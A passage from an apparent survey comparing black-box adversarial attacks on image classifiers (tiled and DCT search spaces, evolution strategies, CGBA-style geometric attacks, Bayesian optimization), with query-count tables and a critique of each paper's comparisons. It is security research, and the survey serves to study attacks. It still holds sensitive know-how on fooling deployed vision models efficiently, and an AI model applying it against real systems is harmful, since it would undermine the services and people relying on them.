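The block DCT at 25% reduces the distortion by 42% after 1,000 queries, while the full-image DCT with the same number of dimensions increases it by 23%. Alignment does not explain the second result. A quarter of the full-image patterns includes the sixteenth that Li and colleagues used successfully, so it should contain at least half of the gradient's length, which by the usual formula is enough to do no worse than pixels. Maho and colleagues suggest that blocks better balance precision in position and in frequency. This may explain why blocks do well, but not why the full-image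 patterns do worse than pixels. The conflict is a reason not to assume that a result from one optimizer holds for another, even for the same network and the same kind of pattern.

Maho and colleagues also gave more weight to patterns that are already strong in the original image, which changes the proposal distribution but leaves the search space almost unchanged. This had a much smaller effect than the change from pixels to blocks. With half of the block patterns, it lowered the distortion from 19.49 to 17.38 after 100 queries, but only from 10.69 to 10.22 after 1,000.

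### When a smaller space hurts

*Less is More* (Garcia, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied bilinear upsampling to HopSkipJump and tested it against an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one on each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attacks were untargeted, with an l-infinity limit of 8/255 and 25,000 queries on 200 images. The table shows the area under the curve of success rate against queries, scaled so that RayS, the fastest attack in the comparison, scores 1. A higher value means the attack fooled more images with fewer queries.

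| Grid before upsampling | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pixels) | 0.967 | 0.537 | 0.832 | 0.344 |
| 64 by 64 | – | – | 0.947 | 0.655 |
| 32 by 32 | – | – | 0.950 | 0.771 |
| 16 by 16 | 0.950 | 0.720 | 0.890 | 0.777 |
| 8 by 8 | 0.804 | 0.574 | – | – |
| 4 by 4 | 0.485 | 0.342 | – | – |

A small grid more than doubles the area on the adversarially trained ImageNet network, but every grid lowers it on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The pixel attack does so well on the CIFAR-10 network that a better gradient estimate can add little, and a 4 by 4 grid leaves only 48 numbers to search over. In a separate run of 40,000 queries on 500 images, the success rate on this network fell from 100% with pixels to 47.2% with the 4 by 4 grid.

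On adversarially trained CIFAR-10, the 16 by 16 grid mostly makes the attack faster. It increased the area under the curve by a third in the shorter run, but raised the final success rate only from 27.2% to 29.8% in the longer one.

The optimizer matters here too. Garcia and colleagues gave the same kind of grids to Sign-OPT, which searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest. On the ordinary ImageNet network, Sign-OPT's area was 0.142 with pixels and between 0.108 and 0.143 with grids. On ordinary CIFAR-10, the best grid reduced it from 0.507 to 0.230. *Hard-label Manifolds* (Garcia, Chen and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, was more favourable to Sign-OPT, reporting efficiency gains of up to 76% for Sign-OPT and 28% for HopSkipJump on adversarially trained networks. In the 2023 tests on such networks, Sign-OPT produced too few successes within the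 perturbation limit for a proper comparison.

Garcia and colleagues explain the gains in terms of the data manifold, the small region of pixel space that contains natural images. They propose that a network's gradient contains information about some of the directions in which natural images vary, and that an attacker who searches fewer dimensions learns more of this information. Adversarially trained networks have gradients that follow the content of the image more closely, so the attacker should gain more from attacking them.

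As evidence, they calculate the mutual information between the gradient and the data in a simple model with Gaussian classes. As the number of dimensions falls, the information per dimension rises but the total information falls.

They also measure how far the adversarial images drift from the originals, using the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the internal features a separate network computes for the two sets of images. Small grids usually reduce this distance, in some cases by a factor of ten or more.

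This distance does not track the query savings. On ordinary CIFAR-10, the 4 by 4 grid reduced the distance from 0.240 to 0.012, but the success rate fell by half. On ordinary ImageNet, the 64 by 64 grid increased the distance from 1.989 to 2.871 and made the attack faster. The manifold account may describe what the perturbations look like, but it does not predict when a smaller space will help. Garcia and colleagues themselves note that adversarial examples are sparser near the manifold.

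They also found that, on CIFAR-10, a 16 by 16 grid reduced the deviation of HopSkipJump's first gradient estimate from the true gradient by about 29% on both networks, but helped the attack only on the adversarially trained one. This supports a simpler explanation, that a better estimate is useful if the attacker is short of queries and the restricted space still contains a small enough perturbation, which depends on the network and the image size.

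### Why the savings differ so much

The savings differ much less when the comparisons use the same baseline. Searching a reduced space instead of pixels cuts queries by a factor of 1.8 for low-frequency NES, slightly under 2 for HopSkipJump, and about 1.8 for the boundary attack after allowing for its halved queries. On the images NES solved, tiling cuts the bandit attack's queries by a factor of 1.7 under l-infinity and 2.4 under l2. Although these attacks differ in method and in how much information they receive, the reductions on ordinary ImageNet networks are all close to a factor of two.

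The query savings are modest given how much smaller the spaces are. All of them have at most a quarter of the original dimensions, and the cutoffs available to the boundary attack went down to about a thousandth. One reason is that a smaller space also loses part of the gradient, which cancels some of the benefit. The other is that most of these experiments kept the number of queries per step fixed, which limited the gain to roughly the square root of what was possible. None of the papers reports retuning that number for the reduced space.

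The comparison also depends on the query budget and the measure of success. Capping queries at 2,000 makes large savings look smaller in the average, and a smaller search space can eventually be a disadvantage when the goal is the smallest possible perturbation. Li, Ji and colleagues found that the tiled bandit failed on 21.4% of images and NES on 39.3% when attacking VGG networks with 2,000 queries under l2. With 10,000 queries, Ilyas and colleagues reported failure rates of 17.2% for the tiled bandit and 11.6% for NES. The two papers used different images and possibly different versions of the network, so these results only hint that tiling helps early and limits the attack later.

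Other differences are real effects of the target. CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 coordinates, so shrinking the search space helps much less and can hurt much more. Adversarial training slows the pixel search, which leaves more room for improvement. Some defences remove high frequencies before the image reaches the network, which can make pixel noise almost useless. When Guo and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 behind JPEG compression or a reduction in colour depth, the pixel version of the boundary attack made no progress in 30,000 queries, while the low-frequency version brought the average squared error down to about 0.001. A ratio of query counts is meaningless here because one of the attacks never succeeds.

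### Spaces learned from other networks

Tiles and cosine patterns are the same for every image and every target. An attacker who has networks similar to the target can use their gradients instead. In *Subspace Attack*, Yan and colleagues keep the update rule of the bandit attack but replace its random direction. In each round, they pick one of their reference networks at random, switch off random parts of it, and compute its gradient at the current image. They use this gradient as the direction to test. Because the parts switched off vary, a few networks can supply many directions.

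The next table compares this attack with the tiled bandit under l-infinity limits of 0.05 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the average and median number of queries, then the failure rate.

| Target network | Tiled bandit | Subspace Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (ImageNet) | 887, 222, 4.2% | 462, 96, 1.1% |
| PNAS-Net (ImageNet) | 1,437, 552, 12.1% | 680, 160, 4.2% |
| SENet (ImageNet) | 1,055, 300, 6.4% | 456, 66, 1.9% |
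| Wide residual network (CIFAR-10) | 713, 266, 1.2% | 392, 60, 0.3% |

The averages fall by about half and the medians by more. On the CIFAR-10 network, half of the successful attacks finished within 60 queries, or 30 rounds. An attacker who started with no knowledge of the gradient could learn little about it in 30 rounds.

Even a poor reference gradient can be much more useful than a random direction. If its cosine with the target's gradient is only 0.1, its squared cosine is 0.01. If a tile space of 7,500 dimensions holds a quarter of the target gradient's squared length, a random direction in that space has an expected squared cosine of 0.25/7,500, or about 0.00003. By this measure, the reference gradient is as good as 300 random tile directions.

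The reference networks provide this advantage mostly by changing which directions the attack proposes. They are therefore part of the optimizer, and they use information that the tiled bandit lacks. Despite its name, the final attack has no fixed search space. It computes new directions for each image and again after every step, and the random switching keeps adding to them. A better search space does explain the advantage in the early experiments, in which Yan and colleagues compared reference gradients with random subspaces.

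The principal components in *QEBA* come closer to testing the space alone. Li and colleagues computed gradients for 280,000 images, averaged over five other networks, and extracted the 9,408 directions that captured the most variation. The attacker used the same directions for every image. This space did no better than bilinear upsampling, which needs no other networks. Li and colleagues suspect that 280,000 gradients were too few for images with 150,528 coordinates. Alternatively, most of what gradients have in common across images may be their smoothness, which a simple grid already captures.

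Garcia and colleagues had similarly mixed results with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a short code and reconstructs them. They trained it on test images and used Sign-OPT to search over the codes. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this worked better than searching over pixels or using bilinear upsampling, but they describe the autoencoder's success as situational because its reconstructions were too crude for fine adjustments.

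The fixed learned spaces therefore improve little on tiles and low frequencies, while gradients recomputed for each image help a great deal. This suggests that the gain in *Subspace Attack* comes mainly from extra information, although the evidence comes from different optimizers and threat models. A matched comparison would give the tiled bandit the same reference networks, for instance to prepare its starting image. Yan and colleagues report that their attack keeps its advantage even when the reference networks are trained on a small set of images separate from the target's training data.

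## Different optimizers in the same search space

If two attacks search the same tiles or the same low-frequency patterns, the search space can't explain a difference in how many queries they need. The difference may come from the optimizer, but the loss, the starting point and the settings often differ too.

### Evolution strategies on the same tiles

Meunier and colleagues ran the bandit attack and several evolution strategies on Inception v3 with the same number of tiles and an l-infinity limit of 0.05. They ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 images with up to 10,000 queries each, and targeted attacks on 1,000 images with randomly chosen targets and up to 100,000 queries each. They also ran the parsimonious attack, a 2019 method that has no fixed tile count and allows only the values −ε and +ε, chosen by discrete optimization. The table gives the results at 50 tiles, and the columns for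 all images count each failed attack as using its full query budget.

| | Untargeted: success | Average, successes | Average, all images | Targeted: success | Average, successes | Average, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 95.1% | 995 | 1,440 | 92.5% | 25,341 | 30,900 |
| Cauchy (1+1)-ES | 97.3% | 510 | 770 | 83.2% | 9,789 | 24,900 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 98.7% | 623 | 740 | 94.0% | 6,768 | 12,400 |
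| Full CMA-ES | 99.2% | 630 | 700 | 100% | 6,662 | 6,700 |
| Parsimonious | 98.4% | 702 | 850 | 100% | 7,184 | 7,200 |

In the untargeted test, (1+1)-ES has the lowest average number of queries over successful attacks, but full CMA-ES does best when failures are included. On the second measure, the three evolution strategies are within 10% of one another, and all need about half as many queries as the bandit. The bandit baseline looks sound, since its average of 995 is close to the 957 that Andriushchenko and colleagues measured on the same network.

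The tile count is the number of tiles along each side of the image. In the CIFAR-10 tests it goes up to 32, the full width of those images. Fifty tiles per side therefore give a search space of 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 dimensions, the same as the 6-pixel tiles in the original bandit attack. However, the attacks enforce the norm limit differently. The evolution strategies pass every number through a hyperbolic tangent scaled by ε, which keeps the perturbation within the limit, while the bandit attack projects its perturbation back inside it.

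Reducing the count to 30 tiles (2,700 numbers) changes the average over all images by only about 10 queries for the bandit and full CMA-ES, but raises it from 770 to 920 for (1+1)-ES. In this range, the choice between the bandit and an evolution strategy matters much more than the number of tiles.

### Why the optimizer matters more in targeted attacks

Over all images, the bandit needs twice as many queries as full CMA-ES in the untargeted test and 4.6 times as many in the targeted test. The gap between (1+1)-ES and full CMA-ES also grows, from 9% to a factor of 3.7.

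The choice of optimizer affects targeted attacks far more than untargeted ones, partly because many untargeted attacks end before the optimizer has learned much from past queries. Half of the successful untargeted (1+1)-ES runs finish within 63 queries. A targeted run has to reach one class out of a thousand, and the median is about 6,000 queries for (1+1)-ES and 4,700 for full CMA-ES.

The shape of the target region also makes targeted attacks harder. *CGBA* (2023), a paper on attacks that use only the predicted label, traced the decision boundary in two-dimensional slices through a few images. The boundary curved gently in untargeted attacks but sharply in targeted ones, where the adversarial region was also narrow. An attacker can reach a broad region with large random steps but needs more controlled steps to enter a narrow one.

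Meunier and colleagues give a similar explanation. They expected the untargeted task to favour fast random exploration, as in (1+1)-ES, and the targeted task to favour methods that adapt a separate step size for each coordinate, as in diagonal CMA-ES. This fits the finding that diagonal CMA-ES outperforms (1+1)-ES. They also expected full CMA-ES to be the most precise for a given number of queries. It performs best, although an average run of 6,662 queries can provide little information about a covariance matrix with 28 million distinct entries.

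The restriction to extreme values helped in the untargeted task but hurt in the targeted one. Meunier and colleagues ran a version of diagonal CMA-ES that submits only −ε or +ε for each tile. The median number of queries fell from 191 to 38 in the untargeted test, but the success rate in the targeted test fell from 94.0% to 64.2%. This version also chooses the values at random, with probabilities that the optimizer adjusts, so the extra noise may explain some of the failures.

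### The loss, the first queries and the settings

Meunier and colleagues repeated the untargeted test with a margin loss based on probabilities. Nothing else changed, yet the (1+1)-ES average over successes fell from 510 queries to 347. That saving of 163 is larger than the gap of 120 between (1+1)-ES and full CMA-ES in the original test. With failures counted as 10,000 queries, the new loss also moves (1+1)-ES from last place among the three strategies to first:

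| Average queries, all images | Cross-entropy | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cauchy (1+1)-ES | 770 | 460 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 740 | 600 |
| Full CMA-ES | 700 | 550 |

These strategies use only the ranking of their candidates, as *You Only Query Once* points out for CMA-ES. Cross-entropy and the probability of the correct class rank candidates identically, so the gain must come from the other term in the margin loss, the probability of the strongest wrong class. This term rewards the attacker for raising the probability of one wrong class instead of only lowering that of the correct class.

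There is no matching bandit run with the margin loss. Comparing (1+1)-ES with that loss to the existing bandit result would show a threefold reduction in queries instead of a twofold one, but the extra reduction would come from the loss. The differences among the three evolution strategies are so small that such a change in loss would outweigh them. Their order also depends on the network. On VGG-16, (1+1)-ES averages 67 queries and full CMA-ES 219, with success rates above 99.5% for both.

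Another part of the evolution strategies' lead over the bandit comes from the first few queries. The evolution strategies start with large random values on every tile, while the bandit starts with the clean image and builds up its perturbation in steps. To test how well random values work alone, Meunier and colleagues sampled tiled perturbations without using the classifier's answers to guide the sampling. They also tried several optimizers that did poorly. All the runs below use 50 tiles, cross-entropy loss and a budget of 10,000 queries, and the medians cover only successful attacks.

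| | Success rate | Median queries | Average, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell's method | 7.3% | 4,076 | 9,600 |
| Sampling without learning | 38.2% | 5 | 6,380 |
| Differential evolution | 76.0% | 149 | 2,930 |
| Gaussian (1+1)-ES | 92.8% | 66 | 1,330 |
| Cauchy (1+1)-ES | 97.3% | 63 | 770 |
| Full CMA-ES | 99.2% | 259 | 700 |

Sampling without learning fools the network on more than a third of the images, usually within a few queries, so the optimizer contributes little on those images. But even with 10,000 attempts, sampling fails on most of the others, while the better optimizers solve nearly all of them, so the tiles alone are not enough. A poor optimizer can do worse than sampling without learning. Powell's method, which improves the solution along one direction at a time, uses a number of queries proportional to the dimension in its initial stage and solves only 7.3% of the images.

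The cleanest comparison is between the two versions of (1+1)-ES, which differ only in the distribution of their random steps. Replacing the Gaussian with the heavier-tailed Cauchy distribution cuts the average number of queries over all images by about 40%. This is probably because the hyperbolic tangent brings a tile to the full limit only as its number goes to infinity, so occasional very large steps get it close to the limit sooner. The advantage may therefore be specific to this way of enforcing the limit.

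The Gaussian version of the (1+1)-ES needs about as many queries as the bandit, 1,330 compared with 1,440. Nearly all of the Cauchy version's advantage over the bandit therefore comes from the choice of sampling distribution, so it is hard to say that evolution strategies as a class are better than gradient estimation with memory.

Uneven tuning is less of a concern, because it would have favoured the bandit if the bandit ran with its published settings. Ilyas and colleagues had chosen those settings on Inception v3, while Meunier and colleagues used the default settings of Nevergrad, a library of derivative-free optimizers, for all the evolution strategies. Meunier and colleagues' main table lists only the best of the optimizers they tried, which slightly favours the evolution strategies, but with 10,000 test images this selection can't explain a factor of two.

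### An adversarially trained network

Meunier and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images, an l-infinity limit of 8/256 and a budget of 20,000 queries. They tested every optimizer with every number of tiles, and this is their only such comparison that includes individual pixels. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average number of queries per successful attack.

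| Tiles per side | Bandit | Cauchy (1+1)-ES | Diagonal CMA-ES | Full CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.1%, 1,429 | 29.5%, 429 | 30.5%, 395 | 30.4%, 363 |
| 20 | 33.8%, 1,802 | 30.5%, 902 | 31.3%, 624 | 40.2%, 1,676 |
| 32 (pixels) | 34.8%, 1,993 | 31.7%, 1,865 | 34.7%, 1,379 | 40.2%, 2,311 |

With 10 tiles per side, all four optimizers solve almost the same share of the images. The search space has only 300 dimensions and probably contains no adversarial perturbation within the limit for most of the unsolved images. The optimizer still affects speed, since the bandit takes more than three times as many queries as any evolution strategy to reach the same success rate.

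In pixel space, success rates range from 31.7% to 40.2%. Full CMA-ES gains the most over its result with 10 tiles, about 10 percentage points, while (1+1)-ES gains only about 2. Comparing the optimizers only in the 10-tile space would therefore miss differences that appear in pixel space. The 10-tile attacks also have low average query counts partly because of survivorship bias, since they succeed only on the easier images.

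The parsimonious attack does slightly better than all of these, with a success rate of 42% and an average of 1,130 queries. Its lead of 1.8 percentage points over full CMA-ES is only 18 images and could be chance, but it also uses fewer queries. It combines a different optimizer with a restriction to extreme values, so we can't tell from this result which of the two helps. The white-box attack in the same test, 20 steps of projected gradient descent, succeeded on only 36% of the images. An attacker with the network's weights can always do at least as well as one without them, so a stronger white-box attack was possible, and the highest achievable success rate is at least 42%.

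### Three evolution strategies on one small grid

Qiu, Custode and Iacca, in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, found much larger differences between optimizers. They evolved a 32 by 32 grid of values for each of three channels (3,072 values) and enlarged it by nearest-neighbour upsampling, which is the same as tiling. All three optimizers used cross-entropy, an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Each table cell gives the success rate, then the average number of queries over successes and over all images.

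| Target network | (1+1)-ES | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 80.2%, 38, 2,006 | 94.9%, 332, 829 | 100%, 156, 156 |
| Inception v3 | 69.5%, 114, 3,127 | 86.9%, 528, 1,766 | 98.9%, 346, 451 |
| ResNet-50 | 70.7%, 89, 2,994 | 89.8%, 533, 1,496 | 99.9%, 281, 294 |

On ResNet-50, CMA-ES needs on average about a tenth as many queries as (1+1)-ES over all images, but three times as many over successful attacks. Qiu and colleagues take the low average over successful attacks as a sign that (1+1)-ES may suit an attacker who can accept a lower success rate. However, that average is low mostly because (1+1)-ES stops succeeding after relatively few queries. The medians are close, at 17 queries for (1+1)-ES and 21 for CMA-ES.

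The differences again grow as the task gets harder. On ResNet-50, with a perturbation limit of 0.09, Qiu and colleagues measured success rates of 95.3% for (1+1)-ES and 100% for CMA-ES. At a limit of 0.01, the rates were 22.1% and 83.5%. In targeted attacks, CMA-ES succeeded on 77.1% of the images, (1+1)-ES on 6.2% and NES on 4.2%. Meunier and colleagues saw a smaller effect when they tightened their limit from 0.05 to 0.01. The gap in success rate between (1+1)-ES and full CMA-ES grew from about 2 percentage points to 8.

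Meunier and colleagues, using 30 tiles, and Qiu and colleagues, using 32, both report a success rate of 98.9% for CMA-ES on Inception v3. But (1+1)-ES with Gaussian steps succeeded on 87.6% of the images at 30 tiles in the first paper and on only 69.5% in the second. The network, loss, limit and budget were the same and the grids almost the same, so most of this gap probably comes from the implementation.

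The initial scale is a likely cause. Qiu and colleagues drew the starting values from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and clipped the perturbation at 0.05. If both are on the same scale, 96% of the values start beyond the limit, so the first candidate after clipping is mostly a random pattern of −0.05 and +0.05. Later steps don't change the image wherever a value stays beyond the limit on the same side. The hyperbolic tangent, unlike clipping, has no completely flat regions.

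NES also had a step size of 1, or 20 times the limit, so its test queries measured the loss far outside the allowed range of perturbations before clipping. It used only one random direction per estimate (a population of one), whereas Ilyas and colleagues used 100 queries per estimate in their NES attack. CMA-ES had a population of 25 and adapts its step size, so it could recover from a poor initial value.

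Qiu and colleagues suggest that CMA-ES did better because it used a population, but say this needs further tests. Their experiment can't separate the effect of the population from the effects of the other features of CMA-ES or of the settings. It does show that CMA-ES works well with little tuning, which is useful in practice, but the tenfold saving is much too large an estimate of the optimizer's general advantage.

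### Geometric attacks in a cosine subspace

Most recent geometric attacks draw their random directions from the low-frequency DCT patterns from earlier work. These attacks follow the decision boundary and look for a point on it that is closer to the original image. CGBA (2023) estimates the gradient at a boundary point as in HopSkipJump. The estimated gradient, the boundary point and the original image define a plane, in which CGBA searches along a semicircle whose diameter runs from the original image to the boundary point. Every other point on the semicircle is closer to the original than the current boundary point, so even a poor estimate can't lengthen the perturbation.

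The main results in *CGBA* compare attacks that use different search spaces. CGBA uses 9,408 low-frequency patterns, HopSkipJump uses all the pixels, and SurFree uses a frequency space with a quarter of the original dimensions. In a separate test on 100 images, SurFree and CGBA use the same reduction factor, the number by which the attacker divides the frequencies on each side. The table shows the median l2 perturbation.

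| Reduction factor | SurFree, 1,000 queries | CGBA, 1,000 queries | SurFree, 10,000 queries | CGBA, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 8.93 | 10.49 | 1.62 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 8.44 | 7.02 | 1.58 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 9.88 | 5.29 | 1.71 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 9.29 | 4.72 | 1.73 | 1.05 |

SurFree's figures at a factor of 2 are identical to those from the main test of 1,000 images, so the other rows are safer to compare. At 1,000 queries, moving SurFree from a factor of 4/3 to 4 increases the perturbation, and so does replacing SurFree with CGBA at a factor of 4/3. Making both changes reduces the perturbation by 41%, so the reduction comes entirely from the interaction between the optimizer and the search space. CGBA uses many queries to estimate one direction, and a smaller space improves that estimate, while SurFree tries directions one at a time.

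With 10,000 queries, CGBA leads at every factor, so its optimizer helps even when the space is large. The targeted version, CGBA-H, has a smaller advantage over AHA, an attack that uses past queries to choose its directions. At a factor of 4, the perturbation after 10,000 queries is 9.57 for CGBA-H and 11.44 for AHA, but the two are almost equal after 1,000. AHA reduces the dimension with a small spatial grid, while CGBA-H uses cosine patterns, so their search spaces match only in the number of dimensions.

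*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 earlier attacks, three of which use a reduced space. It also introduces ARS-OPT, which adds momentum to Sign-OPT's search. ARS-OPT uses the past movement of the search direction to choose a point ahead of the current one, and estimates the gradient there. The paper tests ARS-OPT both on pixels and in a subspace of 9,408 dimensions. The table gives the average l2 perturbation over 1,000 ImageNet images after 10,000 queries.

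| | Inception-v4, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin Transformer, untargeted | Swin Transformer, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, pixels | 11.65 | 32.95 | 10.64 | 21.73 |
| QEBA, subspace | 3.66 | 18.00 | 7.02 | 16.52 |
| CGBA-H, subspace | 4.10 | 20.00 | 7.81 | 17.17 |
| Sign-OPT, pixels | 8.79 | 27.53 | 9.90 | 25.27 |
| ARS-OPT, pixels | 9.30 | 24.02 | 7.21 | 12.99 |
| ARS-OPT, subspace | 3.92 | 15.37 | 3.99 | 8.31 |

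QEBA, which is HopSkipJump in a reduced space, does slightly better than CGBA-H in all four columns, so the reduced space alone can explain CGBA-H's large lead over HopSkipJump at this budget. This weakens the case for the semicircular search. The original main comparison for that search included HopSkipJump but not QEBA.

In pixel space, adding momentum makes the untargeted attack on Inception-v4 slightly worse but cuts the targeted perturbation on the Swin Transformer by almost half. Searching in the subspace then reduces the perturbation in every column of the table. In the targeted attacks, momentum accounts for 72% of the total reduction from pixel-space Sign-OPT to subspace ARS-OPT on the Swin Transformer and 29% on Inception-v4. These shares assume that momentum is added before the subspace. Shares for the opposite order can't be calculated because Xu and colleagues did not run Sign-OPT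 in the subspace.

Among the attacks that already use a reduced space, ARS-OPT has a clear lead on the Swin Transformer, but QEBA is better in the untargeted attack on Inception-v4. Their reduced spaces are similar but not necessarily identical. Two other baselines, SurFree and GeoDA, normally search low frequencies, but Xu and colleagues list them as running without dimension reduction, so the results for SurFree and GeoDA understate what those optimizers can do.

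The score-based attack in *GSBAᴷ* combines CGBA's semicircular search and its 9,408 DCT patterns with gradient estimates that use the class probabilities. Its main competitor, Square Attack, does not use the DCT subspace. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with an l2 limit of 2, both succeed on about 50% of the images after 1,000 queries. After 10,000 queries, GSBAᴷ succeeds on 94.6% and Square Attack on 85.6%. The gap is wider in targeted attacks. With an l2 limit of 4 and 10,000 queries, GSBAᴷ succeeds on 71.6% of the images and Square Attack on 35.5%.

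A test of different subspace sizes suggests that the patterns account for much of this lead. The test used a harder targeted attack, in which the classifier's top two classes must both be chosen targets. After 8,000 queries, GSBAᴷ had a median perturbation of 5.72 in the usual subspace and 10.30 with all frequencies. In the main test of this attack, with a perturbation limit of 6 and 10,000 queries, GSBAᴷ succeeded on 71.6% of the images and an adapted Square Attack on 36.6%. Since its median was 10.30, the full-space version would have met that limit on fewer than half of the images after 8,000 queries, so its lead over Square Attack might have been small or absent.

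Two other baselines, SimBA-DCT and the projection attack of Li, Ji and colleagues, do use low-frequency patterns. They differ from GSBAᴷ in the number of patterns and in how they enforce the limit, so they aren't matched comparisons either.

The ablations in *GSBAᴷ* are better evidence about the optimizer because they keep the subspace fixed. One compares ways of finding the first boundary point in targeted attacks on 100 images. Weighting each random direction by how much it changes the target's probability takes a median of 1,802.5 queries. Using only the sign of the change takes 2,439 and ends farther from the original image, at a distance of 11.30 instead of 9.82. In this test, making better use of the same classifier outputs saves 26% of the queries, much less than one might expect from the gap to Square Attack.

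Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, made a similarly clean comparison by keeping CGBA-H's DCT factors and other settings while changing the search path. The new path uses circles to approximate the boundary between two known points, and setting one of its parameters to zero turns the attack back into CGBA-H. Sun reports that using the estimated curvature improved performance. The benefit may depend on the target, because adversarially trained networks had much flatter boundaries than ordinary ones.

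By contrast, *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps CGBA's search but moves it into an autoencoder's compressed code. They report perturbations one sixth as large as those of earlier attacks in targeted tests on ResNet-50. This gain isn't evidence for a better optimizer, because the main change is to the search space and the autoencoder adds information from its training images.

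Khine and colleagues also argue that their method can double the dimension of the search space. They perturb the original image by adding the difference between two decoded images, and these differences could have up to twice as many dimensions as the code if both codes could vary. During an attack, however, one of the codes is always that of the original image. Only the other varies, so the search space for any single image has no more dimensions than the code.

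## Bayesian optimization and its need for few dimensions

Attacks that use Bayesian optimization have some of the lowest reported query counts, often a few dozen per successfully attacked image. They also search some of the smallest spaces, with between four and about 7,000 dimensions. Some of the papers do not compare Bayesian optimization with random search or another optimizer in the same small space.

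### From past answers to the next query

The Gaussian process, which predicts the scores of untried perturbations, has a kernel k that sets how strongly the scores of two perturbations should correlate. The usual choice in attacks is the Matérn 5/2 kernel,

k(r) = (1 + √5 r + 5r²/3) exp(−√5 r),

where r is the distance between the two perturbations divided by a length scale. The correlation is 1 at r = 0, about 0.52 at one length scale and about 0.01 at three and a half.

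After t queries, the attacker has a list y of t scores, measured relative to the average score she expects. Let K be the t by t matrix of correlations between her past queries, and k(z) the list of correlations between a candidate z and each of those queries. If the kernel has variance 1, the model's prediction and its uncertainty are

μ(z) = k(z)ᵀK⁻¹y

σ²(z) = 1 − k(z)ᵀK⁻¹k(z).

If the only past query scored 2 and the candidate is one length scale away from it, the prediction is about 1.05 and the variance about 0.73. Far from all past queries, the prediction returns to 0 and the variance to 1.

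Expected improvement combines the two. If y* is the best score so far and u = (μ − y*)/σ, it equals

(μ − y*) Φ(u) + σ φ(u),

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. A candidate that should beat the best score by 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, has an expected improvement of 0.11. One that should fall short by 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1, has 0.20, so the attacker queries the second. Some attacks use the upper confidence bound instead, which adds a multiple of σ to μ.

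### Two separate costs

Factorising K takes work proportional to t³, where t is the number of queries, so a model of 10,000 answers needs 125,000 times as much work as a model of 200. Ru, Cobb and colleagues (2020), in *BayesOpt Adversarial Attack*, refit the kernel's settings only once every five queries and still recommend their attack only where queries cost much more than computation. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, use a sparse approximation to avoid the cubic growth.

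The other difficulty is the dimension of the search space. If each of m coordinates runs from 0 to 1, two random points are typically √(m/6) apart, while the standard deviation of that distance stays near 0.24. In 972 dimensions, nearly every pair of random points is therefore about equally far apart. The table shows how the correlation at the typical distance changes with dimension.

| Dimensions | Typical distance | Correlation, length scale fixed at 0.5 | Correlation, length scale growing with √m |
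|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 0.009 | 0.44 |
| 972 | 12.7 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.44 |

With the fixed length scale, past answers provide no information about a typical untried point in 972 dimensions. The model predicts the average with full uncertainty nearly everywhere, so expected improvement hardly distinguishes between candidates. The attacker can fit the length scales to her data, but kernels often have one per coordinate, and she may have only a handful of answers to fit them with.

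### Small grids and the first 200 queries

Shukla and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2019 score-based attack by searching over the values of a small grid. The attacker first draws five random grids, each with 3 by 18 by 18 values, for example. She enlarges each grid to the size of the image by nearest-neighbour upsampling, clips it to the norm limit and queries the classifier. She then fits the Gaussian process to the five scores and uses it to choose every later query. On ImageNet, they tuned the grid's size between 48 and 972 values.

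They tested the attack on 10,000 images with an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and a budget of 200 queries. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average number of queries, counting each failure as 200.

| | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | VGG-16-BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, tiles | 56.6%, 112 | 66.4%, 94 | 62.1%, 104 |
| Parsimonious | 72.3%, 113 | 70.8%, 115 | 60.2%, 130 |
| Bayesian | 74.2%, 64 | 81.6%, 47 | 63.0%, 88 |

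The paper reports that the Bayesian attack uses up to 80% fewer queries, but that figure compares averages over successful attacks only. Over all images, the Bayesian attack uses between 15% and 50% fewer queries than the better rival. Above 1,000 queries, both the parsimonious attack and the bandit attack overtake it.

On all three networks, the median successful attack took six queries. The first five queries are random grids, so at least half of the successes came no later than the first query chosen using the surrogate model. The starting distribution must account for much of this speed, but the paper does not report results for random search on the same grids.

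A smaller test on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, varied the grid but kept the same optimizer. Searching over reduced grids worked better than searching over all 784 pixels, although a grid of nine values was too small. Nearest-neighbour upsampling did about as well as a decoder trained on images, and better than bilinear or bicubic interpolation.

Andriushchenko and colleagues later compared this attack with Square Attack over the first 200 queries. Square Attack, which uses random search and no statistical model, succeeded about 20% more often on every network. The Bayesian results came from Shukla and colleagues, who measured them on a separate sample of 10,000 images. A sample this large makes chance an unlikely explanation, so a Gaussian process is not necessary for a good result with few queries. But Square Attack has its own starting pattern and shapes,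 so the comparison does not show how well random search would have done on the Bayesian attack's grids.

### When every answer is the same

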